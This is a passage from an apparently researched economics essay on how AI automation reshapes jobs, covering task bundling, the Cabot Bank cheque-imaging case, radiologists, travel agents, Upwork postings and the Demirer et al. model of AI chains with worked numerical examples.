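The decline came later, and Dutt attributes it partly to mobile banking, which reduced the need for branches. Cash machines had made branches cheaper, and lower prices can attract more customers. But phones gave customers a substitute for branches, and saving tellers' time could not make up for that. The elasticity condition therefore explains the years of growth fairly well, but it takes demand for branches as given, so nobody could have used it to predict the later fall.

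### Amodei's last 10 per cent

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (Fortune, 2026). He sounded different at a press briefing on 5 May 2026, according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, everyone does the other 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. He credited the argument to Imas and to Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo.

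The O-ring model can produce this result. Suppose a job has ten equal tasks and machines do nine of them as well as the worker used to. The worker now spends the whole day on the last task and does it ten times as well, so output rises tenfold. The result is fragile, though, because the machines' shortcomings multiply across the nine tasks. If they were 10% worse than the worker at each task, output would rise only about fourfold, and if they were 23% worse, it would not rise at all.

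Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If the last 10% of a job takes as long as before, saving time alone lets a worker finish at most ten times as many cases, and only if the other 90% takes no human time. If checking the AI's work takes another 10% of the original hours, the limit drops to five times as many.

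Whether there would be work for all these more productive people depends on demand. If firms pass all the savings on to customers, a tenfold rise in productivity cuts the price by 90%, and employment holds steady if customers buy ten times as much. With a price elasticity of 0.5, they would buy about three times as much, and roughly a third of the workers would remain. Demand for some services might grow tenfold, since many people who need a lawyer can't afford one. Companies seem less likely to want ten times as many audits. Amodei said that firms could choose between doing the same with fewer resources and doing more with the same, and that doing more "requires creativity".

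The effect on workers also depends on which 10% is left, which the remark leaves out. If it is the expert part, people who can do it may earn more, but they may not include those who spent their days on the other 90%. If it is the easy part, more people can do the job and pay is likely to fall, as it did for inventory clerks.

Employers also have the most reason to automate the last 10% next. Imas gives the example of a $10 million investment that automates a single task. If the worker still has 19 other tasks, the firm saves some of that person's time, but if the automated task was the only one left, the firm saves the whole salary. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that workers in such jobs could become more valuable with each advance, until a machine can do the final task and the job disappears almost at once. Gans adds that pay might stop rising before then, because an employer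 who can credibly threaten to automate the whole job has less reason to offer a raise.

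## How firms split, merge or keep jobs after automation

After automating a task, firms can also change who does the remaining tasks, and this can affect pay and headcount as much as the automation itself. In the firm that handles cases, each case needs an interview (2 hours at $20 an hour), an analysis (3 hours at $60) and a report (3 hours at $40). When a hand-off takes 2 hours, the cheapest arrangement is for one analyst to do all three tasks, which costs $480. The table shows what happens if software takes over a task, assuming nobody has to spend time interpreting its output, or if hand-offs become quicker.

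| What changes | Cheapest arrangement | Labour cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One $60 job of 8 hours | $480 |
| Software does the interview | One $60 job of 6 hours | $360 |
| Software does the analysis | One $40 job of 5 hours | $200 |
| Hand-offs take 1 hour, with nothing automated | Three jobs, at $20, $60 and $40 | $440 |

In both automation cases, the firm keeps the remaining tasks together, because splitting them would still cost more than it saved when each hand-off takes 2 hours.

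In the last row, a firm loses half its analyst jobs without automating any task. It handles four cases a day and used to employ four analysts. Once hand-offs take an hour, it employs two analysts, two writers and a clerk. Headcount rises from four to five because hand-offs add two hours of work to each case, but average pay falls from $60 an hour to $44.

The assumption that the software's output takes no time to absorb matters. If the analyst needed 2 hours to make sense of an automated interview, as they do with a clerk's notes, the software would save nothing.

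### Machines that split jobs and machines that widen them

In his paper on task bundling, Gans finds that automating a task inside a job splits the job if the machine has standardised interfaces, meaning that people can supply its inputs and use its outputs without knowing the rest of the case. With a blood test, for example, the nurse who draws the sample and the doctor who reads the result need never meet. If the firm's analysis software took a standard form and returned findings that any writer could use immediately, the firm would hire a clerk for the interviews and a writer for the reports. This would cost $160 a case, compared with $200 for one person doing both. The split would save money as long as the writer needed less than an hour to catch up on each case.

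Other machines work well only if the operator knows the case, for example because they have to tell the software which of a client's records to distrust. Gans finds that this kind of automation widens the range of tasks in a job. This is probably because the worker has to stay with the case anyway and now has time for neighbouring tasks. The result holds for jobs in the middle of the expertise range, and only while the number of jobs stays the same.

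AI that reduces the context lost in a hand-off can also lead firms to regroup tasks without automating any, as in the last row of the table. Gans finds that reorganisation is abrupt when a machine has standardised interfaces or when the number of jobs changes.

Whether a firm splits, merges or keeps jobs determines which skills it pays for. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans, leaving radiologists to consult with other doctors and oversee the model. One radiologist scores 1.0 at consulting and 0.2 at oversight, and another scores 0.6 at both. In a broad role that uses the two skills equally, they are worth the same. If the hospital creates two specialist roles, the first radiologist is worth far more because they can do only consulting. In the first version of his paper, Gans showed that a study that ignores such redesign can get even the direction of AI's effect on wages wrong. The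 error could go either way, so researchers can correct it only by measuring how jobs changed.

Demirer and colleagues also leave open whether jobs will become broader or narrower. In their long-run model, the firm chooses job boundaries and AI use together. As before, hourly pay is the sum of the skills a job requires, and the worker who passes work on spends the time needed to hand it over. In their example, three tasks need 3, 1 and 2 units of skill and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Handing work over takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. The cheapest design combines the first two tasks and costs 18, compared with 18.5 for three separate jobs, because it avoids a 3-hour hand-off by the most skilled worker.

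Extending the example from Demirer and colleagues shows that AI can favour either narrower or broader jobs. If AI does the first task and a person needs only 1 unit of skill to check it, explaining costs little, and three separate jobs cost 10.5, compared with 11 for the combined design. If AI instead cuts the second task to half an hour, the combined design costs 12 and three jobs cost 17, which makes the case for a broad job much stronger. AI may also shorten the hand-offs themselves by summarising one worker's work for the next, which favours narrower jobs. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much skill and time AI removes from each task and how much coordination remains.

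### When AI assists and when it takes the task away

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano and colleagues model a job with two tasks, in which a firm can use the same AI in two ways. The AI can assist with one task while the worker still does both, or it can do that task alone and leave the worker with the other. The firm's choice depends on whether it is willing to pay the cost of separating the tasks.

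Suppose a service consists of two tasks, each taking a worker 4 hours at $50 an hour, so it costs $400 (the numbers are invented). A free AI assistant that halves the time on one task cuts the cost to $300. Alternatively, an AI system could do that task alone for a $20 fee, and the worker would spend 4 hours on the other task plus the time needed to pick up where the AI stopped. If picking up takes less than about 1 hour 36 minutes, the firm separates the tasks and the bundle is weak, while a longer time makes the bundle strong.

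If picking up takes half an hour, each case needs 4.5 hours of human work, compared with 6 under assistance. To keep all its staff, the firm would have to sell 78% more cases after separating the tasks, but only 33% more if the AI assisted. Garicano and colleagues find that separation reduces demand for labour when customers' demand is inelastic enough. In this example, if prices fall in line with costs, the elasticity must exceed about 1.2 to maintain employment. Some of the revenue also goes to the owner of the AI.

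The strength of a bundle also depends on how well the AI assists the worker. If the AI cut the assisted task to 1 hour, the whole service would cost $250, and separating the tasks would save money only if picking up took less than 36 minutes. A very good AI assistant can therefore make a firm less inclined to take the task away from the worker, at least while the worker spends little time on it.

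### One technology, two floors of a bank

The clearest evidence that firms can choose how to reorganise jobs comes from an older technology. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied a large American bank, given the pseudonym Cabot Bank. In 1994 it began photographing cheques digitally and using software to read the amounts. Until then, a paper cheque could be in only one place at a time, so staff spent much of the day moving paper or looking for it. The bank's two cheque-processing departments, which were on different floors, reorganised in opposite directions.

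| | Downstairs: ordinary deposits | Upstairs: problem cheques |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs before | One operator did every task | Separate clerks for overdrafts, stopped payments and signatures |
| Jobs after | Preparers, keyers and balancers | One clerk handled every problem on an account |
| Workers before | 67 per million cheques | 650 per 65,000 problem cheques |
| Workers after | 53 per million cheques | 470 per 65,000 problem cheques |
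| Hourly pay before (1998 dollars) | $10.03 | $10.64 |
| Hourly pay after | $9.51 for preparers, $11.00 for balancers, up to $13.50 for the best keyers | $13.50 on average |

Downstairs, one operator used to remove staples, type in each amount, add up the deposit and find any errors. Software took over the typing for cheques it could read, about 57% of them by 1999. The bank then divided the remaining work among people who prepared the cheques, people who typed the amounts the software couldn't read, and people who found errors. Average pay rose by between about 2% and 12%, depending on the typists' bonuses, but the preparers earned less than the old operators. Autor and colleagues suspect that the bank had given one person all these tasks mainly to avoid carrying paper between desks, which was no longer necessary once images of the cheques could be sent instantly.

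Upstairs, easier movement of information should also have favoured narrow jobs, but the work there overlapped more. A customer short of money might write several cheques and then ask the bank to stop them. That could create an overdraft, a stopped payment and a signature check, and three clerks would each see part of the problem. Sometimes the bank wrongly charged the customer two fees. Clerks in the managers' focus groups agreed that one person should deal with everything on an account. The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs".

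The upstairs reorganisation began before the imaging system arrived, and it cut the number of workers from 650 to 530. Imaging reduced the number to 470 over the following year. Reorganisation therefore accounted for two-thirds of the reduction, although it didn't depend on the new technology. When the researchers asked why the bank hadn't reorganised years earlier, managers said they had been busy absorbing other banks. Autor and colleagues think the expected savings from imaging may have persuaded the bank to reorganise.

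The higher pay upstairs didn't necessarily go to the same people. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a summary by the same three economists, reports that managers began recruiting people with a record of solving problems, which favoured applicants with some college education. The clerks also got 80 hours of training, and the bank raised pay partly because competitors valued their new skills. People with only a high-school education had held almost all of the 180 positions that disappeared upstairs, though high turnover allowed the bank to cut those jobs without layoffs.

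This evidence comes from one bank, whose managers supplied the productivity figures. The technology didn't fully determine their choices, since some other banks kept narrow jobs for problem cheques after introducing imaging. Downstairs, Cabot simply followed a template from the equipment supplier. A theory of job boundaries can identify the cheaper arrangement, but a firm may need a determined manager to adopt it, at least in the short run.

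### Radiologists, travel agents and accountants

Radiologists have kept their jobs and become busier. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, American regulators have cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, yet training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025. The article gives average pay that year as $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives it as $571,000.

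The usual explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans and 17.8% talking to colleagues. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that much of the non-reading time went to teaching and interventional radiology (procedures such as biopsies that use imaging for guidance), which many radiologists don't do. A radiologist who only read scans and talked to colleagues, in the same proportion, would spend about two-thirds of the time reading scans.

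Radiologists' jobs have also been narrowing, for reasons that may have little to do with AI. The share who do no interventional work rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). So reading scans and doing procedures can't be very expensive to separate, and radiologists who now mostly read scans are more exposed to automation than the average for the profession suggests.

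High demand, the law and insurance rules have also protected radiologists' jobs. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, productivity rose 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, and hospitals laid off no radiologists. Demand was high enough to absorb the time saved. By law, a doctor must read the scan and sign the report when using most approved AI tools, and many malpractice insurers won't cover diagnoses that software makes alone. It is difficult to tell how strong the bundle would be without those rules.

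Keeping AI inside the job hasn't always improved the work, although the theory of strong bundles assumes that it does. Among 43 American clinics that screened for breast cancer between 1998 and 2002, the seven that adopted early detection software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. They calculated that a hospital would usually do better to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to have them work on it together. Today's systems are much better, but the finding shows that work can also be divided by case. Social media platforms already divide moderation this way, and Works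 in Progress reports that machines make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook.

Travel agents are the standard example of a weak bundle. Customers could search for flights and buy tickets online without an agent, and agents' employment is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000, according to Silicon Continent. The agents who remained moved into luxury and complicated trips and began charging planning fees. Their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

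Garicano writes there that the remaining travel agents earn more because the machine took over the weak part of the job. That is probably part of the reason, but the average would also rise if the lowest-paid agents left. Travel agents as a group now earn less than half what they earned at the peak, relative to average private-sector pay. The remaining job improved, but most of the people who might have held it work elsewhere or have retired.

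Accounting contains both kinds of bundle. In 2013 a study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94% chance of automating accountants and auditors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million of them and projects 5% growth through 2034, but a 6% fall for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Garicano's explanation is that a firm can separate recording transactions from the rest of the work, but it can't easily separate an accountant's calculations from interpreting the law for a client and taking responsibility for an audit.

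The contrast fits the theory, though these are projections, and Garicano classified the bundles after seeing which occupations had done well. If a bundle counts as strong because the job survived, no outcome could disprove the theory. A fairer test would measure, before AI arrives, how costly each job's tasks are to separate, and then check whether those costs predict which jobs firms split.

### Early evidence from AI

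Demirer and colleagues don't test their predictions about job boundaries. They argue that firms haven't had enough time to reorganise, or workers to retrain, since AI tools became common. Freelance work may change sooner, because a client can put a new combination of tasks into one posting without rearranging a department.

In a November 2026 report for OpenAI and Upwork, Chin and colleagues compared AI-related postings on Upwork with other postings. They classed a posting as AI-related if it asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output. AI-related postings contained 3.35 distinct tasks on average, compared with 3.19 for the others. These postings were less likely to ask for one or two tasks and more likely to ask for three or four, but no more likely to ask for five or more.

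AI-related postings differed from other postings more in their combinations of tasks than in the number of tasks. For each pair of tasks in a posting, Chin and colleagues counted how many postings had contained the same pair before generative AI. On average, 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related postings were uncommon (found in fewer than 200 earlier postings), compared with 2.4% in other postings. For example, some clients wanted one person to generate video with AI, edit it and add motion graphics.

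In 98.6% of the uncommon pairs, both tasks had appeared separately in at least 200 earlier postings, so clients were mostly combining existing tasks. But 200 is a low threshold. A task that had appeared in only 300 earlier postings would form an uncommon pair with almost any other task, because few tasks would have appeared alongside it 200 times. Pairs that join an AI task to a traditional one are the largest group, so some of the apparent novelty may reflect how rare AI tasks used to be rather than any regrouping of ordinary work.

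AI-related projects were also bigger. Their fixed-price budgets were 52% higher than those of other projects in the same category and month. On hourly contracts, rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Together, these increases make the bill about 43% higher, close to the gap in fixed budgets, so the difference seems to come mainly from the amount of work.

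These findings don't show that AI made clients combine tasks. Clients who want AI products may simply have more ambitious projects, and the study doesn't follow the same client before and after adopting AI. It adjusts for category, month and number of tasks, but the tasks themselves may still differ. Freelance projects also differ from permanent jobs, because a client can hire someone for one part of a larger role without deciding what that person will do the following month. The study is good evidence of which combinations of tasks clients now buy, but weaker evidence of how employers will redesign permanent jobs.

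Ordinary job advertisements have the opposite problem, because they cover permanent jobs but often use stock phrases. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which analyses 750 million Chinese advertisements, ranks pairs of tasks by how quickly they have started to appear together since late 2023. The paper gives this ranking in an appendix and warns that it isn't evidence of job redesign, since employers may just be adding standard phrases about coordination and reporting.

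### How much protection a strong bundle gives

Garicano and colleagues argue that bundling protects jobs and workers' share of revenue. Bundling most directly protects the job's content, since the number of people who hold the job still depends on demand. In the two-task example, AI cuts the work on each case from 8 hours to 6 even when the bundle is strong, so a firm would need a quarter fewer workers if demand stayed the same.

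Bundles can also weaken. The downstairs bank job was probably hard to divide until cheque images made it easier. Responsibility, which Garicano treats as a reason to keep a human in accounting, can also move to a software supplier. Works in Progress describes an AI system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Its supplier agrees to compensate clinics for damage caused by a wrong classification, provided they use the system exactly as the regulator approved. The conditions are strict, and one narrow test is very different from an audit, but the arrangement shows that a company can accept liability as part of selling its software.

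The cost of separating tasks protects workers only from AI that can do some of their tasks but not all. If AI could do every task in the bundle, the firm would have nothing to separate. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, models a related case, in which doing one task makes a worker better at others. In the model, automating the first few of these tasks has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks has a larger effect, because the firm can then use the automation fully.

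The case-handling firm shows how suddenly a job could disappear. Suppose anyone who takes over a case needs 2 hours to catch up, whether a person or software did the earlier work. Software that does only the interview saves nothing, so the analyst's job appears safe. If software can later do the analysis too, the firm needs only a writer for 5 hours at $40, and the cost of a case falls from $480 to $200. The analyst's job disappears, though the firm's payroll after the first step would have shown no sign of this.

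It is uncertain how soon AI will do whole bundles of tasks, because METR's long time horizons come from self-contained tasks and models have done less well on real office work. Garicano adds that organisations need someone who has the authority to settle conflicts and can be sued or dismissed if things go wrong. This need may keep some people in charge for a long time without preserving the jobs of everyone who works for them.

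A strong bundle can also protect one worker and leave another exposed. Gans shows that a firm may keep its most expert job intact and eliminate the less expert job whose task was automated. The case-handling firm with 1-hour hand-offs handles four cases a day with two analysts, two writers and a clerk. Software then takes over the interviews and drafts the reports. For each case, an analyst still spends an hour on the interview notes and 3 hours on the analysis, and now spends another hour checking the draft. The firm needs two and a half analysts, no writers and no clerk. Demand for analysts has risen by a quarter while the total staff has halved, so a researcher who followed only the analysts would conclude that AI had helped.

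Garicano concedes that AI is disrupting junior career ladders. The expert jobs that survive automation may also depend on the junior jobs that disappear, if juniors used to become experts by doing the work that software now does. Radiology already faces a version of this problem. Its AI tools can detect abnormalities, measure tumours and sometimes suggest a diagnosis. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that doctors can't safely delegate a task to a machine unless they understand the task well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

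## Why small gains in AI can trigger large reorganisations

When each hand-off took 2 hours, software that did only the interview saved the case-handling firm nothing, but software that could also do the analysis removed the analyst's job. Similar jumps can occur within one person's work, even without hand-offs. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, this happens because a worker who gives AI several consecutive steps checks only the last one. Whether AI should do a step therefore depends on the steps around it, and slightly better AI can cause several steps to be reassigned at once.

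### What an AI chain costs

In the short-run version of the model, jobs and wages are fixed. One worker must complete every step in a sequence, where a step is the smallest unit of work. For each step, the firm picks the method that takes the least of the worker's time.

A manual step takes a known number of minutes. In an augmented step, the worker prompts the AI, checks the output and tries again if it is wrong. If one round takes 4 minutes and the AI is right half the time, the worker needs two rounds on average, so the step takes an average of 8 minutes. In general, the average time is the time for one round divided by the AI's success rate.

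AI can automate a step only as part of an AI chain, which is a run of consecutive steps with one check at the end. For example, a data scientist might define a business question, fetch the data, build an analysis, draft a report and present it. The data scientist could ask the AI for the report, leave it to fetch the data and run the analysis along the way, and read only the report. Fetching and analysing would then take no human time, but the report would be right only if the AI got all three steps right. A chain of *n* steps costs

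*c* = *t*ₙ / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Here *t*ₙ is the time to prompt the AI and check the last step, and each *q* is the AI's chance of getting that step right. Adding a step doesn't lengthen the check, but it makes failure more likely. A ten-step chain succeeds 35% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and 60% if each is 95% reliable. That five-point gain cuts the time the worker spends prompting and checking by about 42%.

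### A chain can include steps that people do better

Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three steps. The times below are in minutes, though the original example has no units.

| | By hand | One AI attempt, with checking | AI success rate | Expected time with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

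If each step is judged separately, the person should do steps 1 and 2 and the AI should do step 3, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three as a chain, the total time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The worker rejects the result almost three times on average before accepting it, but still saves about 20 minutes.

The person does step 2 in about half the time it would take with AI. Chaining only steps 2 and 3 would take 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately. But adding step 1 to that chain takes only 0.8 minutes more, because the AI rarely fails at it, and saves 25 minutes of manual work. Having the AI do step 2 is therefore worthwhile even though it does the step badly, because the quick check at the end can then cover step 1 too.

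Demirer and colleagues prove that, however large a person's advantage at a step, the right neighbouring steps can make it cheaper to give that step to AI. The proof covers a step and its immediate neighbours, holding the rest of the workflow fixed. They also prove that once AI does the step, making AI more reliable at it or its neighbours never makes it worth giving the step back to a person. An exposure score rates each task separately, so it would wrongly count step 2 as safe.

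### The same steps in a different order

Exposure scores can also be too high. Suppose a workflow has two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand or 6 minutes per AI attempt, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand or 3.5 minutes per AI attempt, and the AI succeeds 30% of the time.

If the steps alternate between easy and hard, doing everything by hand is fastest, at 28 minutes. Using AI for one easy step takes 8.6 minutes, slightly more than the 8 it takes by hand, and chaining an easy step with a hard one takes at least 16.7 minutes, compared with 14 by hand. If the two easy steps come first, the AI can chain them in 6 / (0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2 minutes, instead of 16 by hand, and the total falls to about 24.2. AI now does half the steps, although only their order has changed.

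Even if two easy steps were adjacent, a firm that tried AI on one at a time would find it slower than its staff and might give up. It would save time only by using AI for both together.

The February 2026 version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does background research, drafts slides and invents examples in one block of preparation, so AI can do much of this work and the lecturer can check it once at the end. A tutor does similar tasks between exchanges with a student, and has to check each result before going on.

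To measure how scattered the suitable steps are, Demirer and colleagues define a fragmentation index. They imagine a planner who knows in advance which steps the AI will get right first time. The planner gives each unbroken run of those steps to the AI, with one check per run, and does every other step separately in the cheaper way. The index is the average cost of this plan. If each check takes one unit of time and no step takes less than that by hand, the index is

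Σ(1 − *qᵢ*) × min(*mᵢ*, 1/*qᵢ*) + Σ*qᵢ* − Σ*qᵢ*₋₁*qᵢ*

where *mᵢ* is the time step *i* takes by hand. The first sum is the expected cost of the steps the AI fails, and the other two together give the expected number of runs. Only the last sum depends on the order of the steps. It multiplies the success rates of neighbouring steps, so it is largest when the reliable ones are next to each other.

Suppose a job has four steps that each take 2 units by hand, and the AI succeeds 90% of the time on two of them and 10% of the time on the other two. The index is 5.55 if the reliable and unreliable steps alternate and 4.91 if the reliable ones come first. The lowest achievable costs are 6.22 and 5.23, so the index ranks the two orders correctly and is fairly close to the true costs. But the index is only mathematically guaranteed to be between 0.25 and 1.25 times the lowest cost, so an index of 5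 could mean a true cost anywhere from 4 to 20.

### Why better AI can change nothing and then a lot

Demirer and colleagues use a two-step example to show what happens as AI quality rises from 0 to 1. The AI's success rate on the easy step equals its quality. Its success rate on the hard step is its quality raised to the eleventh power, as if the hard step were eleven easy ones in a row. The hard step takes 6 minutes by hand and the easy step takes 8. An AI attempt at the easy step, or at the hard step followed by the easy one, takes 4 minutes.

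| AI quality | Cheapest arrangement | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.50 | Worker does both steps by hand | 14 minutes |
| 0.50 to 0.92 | AI does the easy step and the worker checks it | Falls from 14 to 10.3 minutes |
| Above 0.92 | AI does both steps and the worker checks once | Falls from 10.3 to 4 minutes |

Raising the AI's quality from 0 to 0.5 saves no time, and raising it from 0.92 to 1 saves more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.92. An increase of 0.01 saves about three seconds just below 0.92 and about 80 seconds just above it.

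At the threshold, the two arrangements take the same total time, so a manager watching costs would notice little at first. But the work changes abruptly. A worker who was valuable for doing the hard step by hand used to spend 6 minutes on it and about 4 checking the easy step, and now spends all 10 minutes prompting and checking.

The example leaves out the cost of reorganising. If redesigning the work cost the equivalent of 3 minutes per case, nearly a third of the total, the firm would wait until AI quality reached about 0.95. Even this expensive redesign delays the change by only about three percentage points of AI quality, because the saving grows quickly past the threshold. How many months the delay lasts depends on how fast the AI's success rates rise on the firm's own work.

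This pattern resembles the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology yields little until firms reorganise around it. In the model, however, the firm reorganises only by changing which steps AI does, and leaves the jobs as they are.

A workflow with 20 steps, about the average number of tasks that O*NET lists for an occupation, has roughly 166 million possible arrangements, but Demirer and colleagues give a method that finds the cheapest one with only a few hundred calculations. The larger difficulty is data, because the method requires a success rate and a checking time for every step, and most firms have probably measured neither.

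Sudden change within firms can also look gradual across the economy, because firms reach their thresholds at different times. Demirer and colleagues show that if firms differ in how well they use the same AI, the economy can shift smoothly from manual work to supervising AI because the set of firms for which AI is worthwhile changes, even though no single firm alters its own mix of the two. Their proof assumes that all firms organise work in the same way, so it doesn't settle how gradual the change would be. Many firms rent the same few models, so a new release could push a lot of them over a threshold at about the same time.

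### Which assumptions the savings depend on

In the model, a worker can keep retrying until the AI succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier failures. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time on some tasks and failed every time on others of similar length. Suppose the AI likewise always completes the three-step chain in 26% of cases and always fails in the rest. The worker would try once, spend 4 minutes checking, and do the failed cases the old way at 35.4 minutes each. The average would be about 30 minutes per case, so the chain would save 14% of the time instead of 56%.

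Attempts are also free in the model. Demirer and colleagues compare this to a subscription, and argue that charging for each attempt wouldn't change the forces involved. It could change the size of the saving, though. The three-step chain needs nearly four attempts per case, compared with about one in the original arrangement. If each attempt cost as much as 5 minutes of the worker's time, the saving would drop from 20 minutes to about 6.

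The most important assumption is probably that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. In the three-step example, checking step 1 alone takes 25 minutes, yet a 4-minute check after step 3 is assumed to catch any mistake in it. Some checks do work this way, as when a programmer runs a finished program and sees that something failed without reading all the code. But a wrong figure early in a financial analysis may leave no trace in a well-written report. If the final check took 9 minutes instead of 4, the chain would lose all its advantage over the original arrangement. The paper acknowledges that longer chains could take longer to check, and says that chaining would still save time if the extra checking took less time than doing the added step separately.

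Multiplying success rates assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. But one misunderstanding of the client's question could spoil every step, and the chain would then succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the extreme case of the four-step example, the AI would get everything right on the 30% of attempts where it managed the hard steps. Doing the whole workflow as a single chain would then take 11.7 minutes, whatever the order of the steps. Related failures therefore favour longer chains and weaken the case for a fragmentation index.

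The model also has a fixed list of steps in a fixed order. A firm that could move the two easy steps together would save nearly 4 minutes a case without any improvement in AI. It could also drop steps that exist only for human convenience, or add new ones such as writing instructions for the AI. The model therefore probably understates how much firms can gain by redesigning work.

### When doing one task teaches another

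The first stages of automation can be disappointing when doing one task makes a worker better at others, as in Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation*. In his example, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), a programmer spends half the day coding and half debugging. If AI does the coding, the programmer has to debug unfamiliar code.

If a programmer spends four hours a day writing code and four debugging it, AI that writes the code saves 4 hours, counting only the task it takes over. If the programmer debugs the unfamiliar code at 80% of the usual speed, debugging takes 5 hours and AI saves 3. At half speed, debugging takes 8 hours and AI saves nothing, so the programmer might do better to keep writing some of the code. Once AI can also debug, the programmer no longer needs to know the code, and the firm saves the whole day apart from any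 checking.

Trammell's mechanism concerns what people lose by not doing the work themselves, rather than checks or the order of steps. Better checking tools therefore wouldn't remove it, although good explanations from the AI might. Trammell thought a paper by Shen and Tamkin had found "basically just that". Marginal Revolution took the argument as a reason to expect AI to affect growth much more slowly than the models' abilities suggest, and then perhaps all at once.

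Removing one task from a job can also make workers more productive at the tasks that remain. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan purchases and collect payment. When they scanned faster, they took longer to collect payments, which suggests that the two tasks competed for the same effort. Cashiers rotated between the normal job and a scanning-only job, and their scanning productivity rose by more than 10% when they only scanned. If a customer takes 6 minutes to scan and 2 to charge, removing the payment task would save about 2.5 minutes rather than 2. Trammell's mechanism is more plausible in work that depends on understanding a particular case, such as debugging or diagnosis, than in routine work that mainly requires effort.

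Trammell adds that automating many workflows could raise output by even more if machines also learn by doing and can handle a wider range of tasks than any one person. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) studies a related idea, that data from one task helps machines with others. In its simulations of tasks that complement each other, stronger data sharing between tasks gives automation a one-time boost but doesn't raise its long-run speed. Automation advances roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, so it advances about as much from year 1 to year 10 as from year 10 to year 100. These results are about how quickly machines take over tasks, whereas Trammell's are about how much output rises when they do, so both could be true. Neither has been tested against data on whole workflows.

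### Evidence that AI use comes in runs

To test the chain model, researchers need to know whether AI could do each step, whether people use AI for it, and where it comes in the order of work. To judge whether AI could do a task, Demirer and colleagues used the human exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, in which 44% of O*NET tasks fall into the two exposed groups. They measured actual use with Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, to O*NET tasks. By this measure, people did 13% of tasks with AI. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they asked the language model GPT-5-mini to put the tasks of each of 872 occupations in the most reasonable order.

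They also used 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, from the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), whose members document the steps in the order people perform them. These steps have no AI ratings, so the researchers gave each one the rating of the most similar O*NET task if the match was close enough. Only 15% of the steps had such a match. The researchers counted the rest as unexposed and manual, which left 4% done with AI.

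In the occupations, steps done with AI came in runs averaging 1.45 steps, longer than when the researchers shuffled the order at random. In the APQC processes, the average was 1.16, compared with 1.09 after shuffling. The runs are still short, and at least 55% of those in the occupations contain only one step and so are not chains. Demirer and colleagues expect runs to lengthen as AI improves.

They then compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before it was, and the same was true of the task just after it. The difference shrank to 4 to 6 points when they compared tasks within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. In these narrower comparisons, tasks two places away made no detectable difference, as one would expect if chains are short.

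However, the data don't show chains directly. Two neighbouring tasks count as a run even if different people asked Claude about them and checked every answer. Neighbouring tasks also tend to involve similar work, such as drafting and editing, so AI use could cluster without anyone skipping a check. Among tasks that people mostly delegated to Claude in full, the neighbour effect fell to 1 or 2 points in the stricter comparisons and was often indistinguishable from zero. These tasks are closer to what the theory means by automation, but there were few of them.

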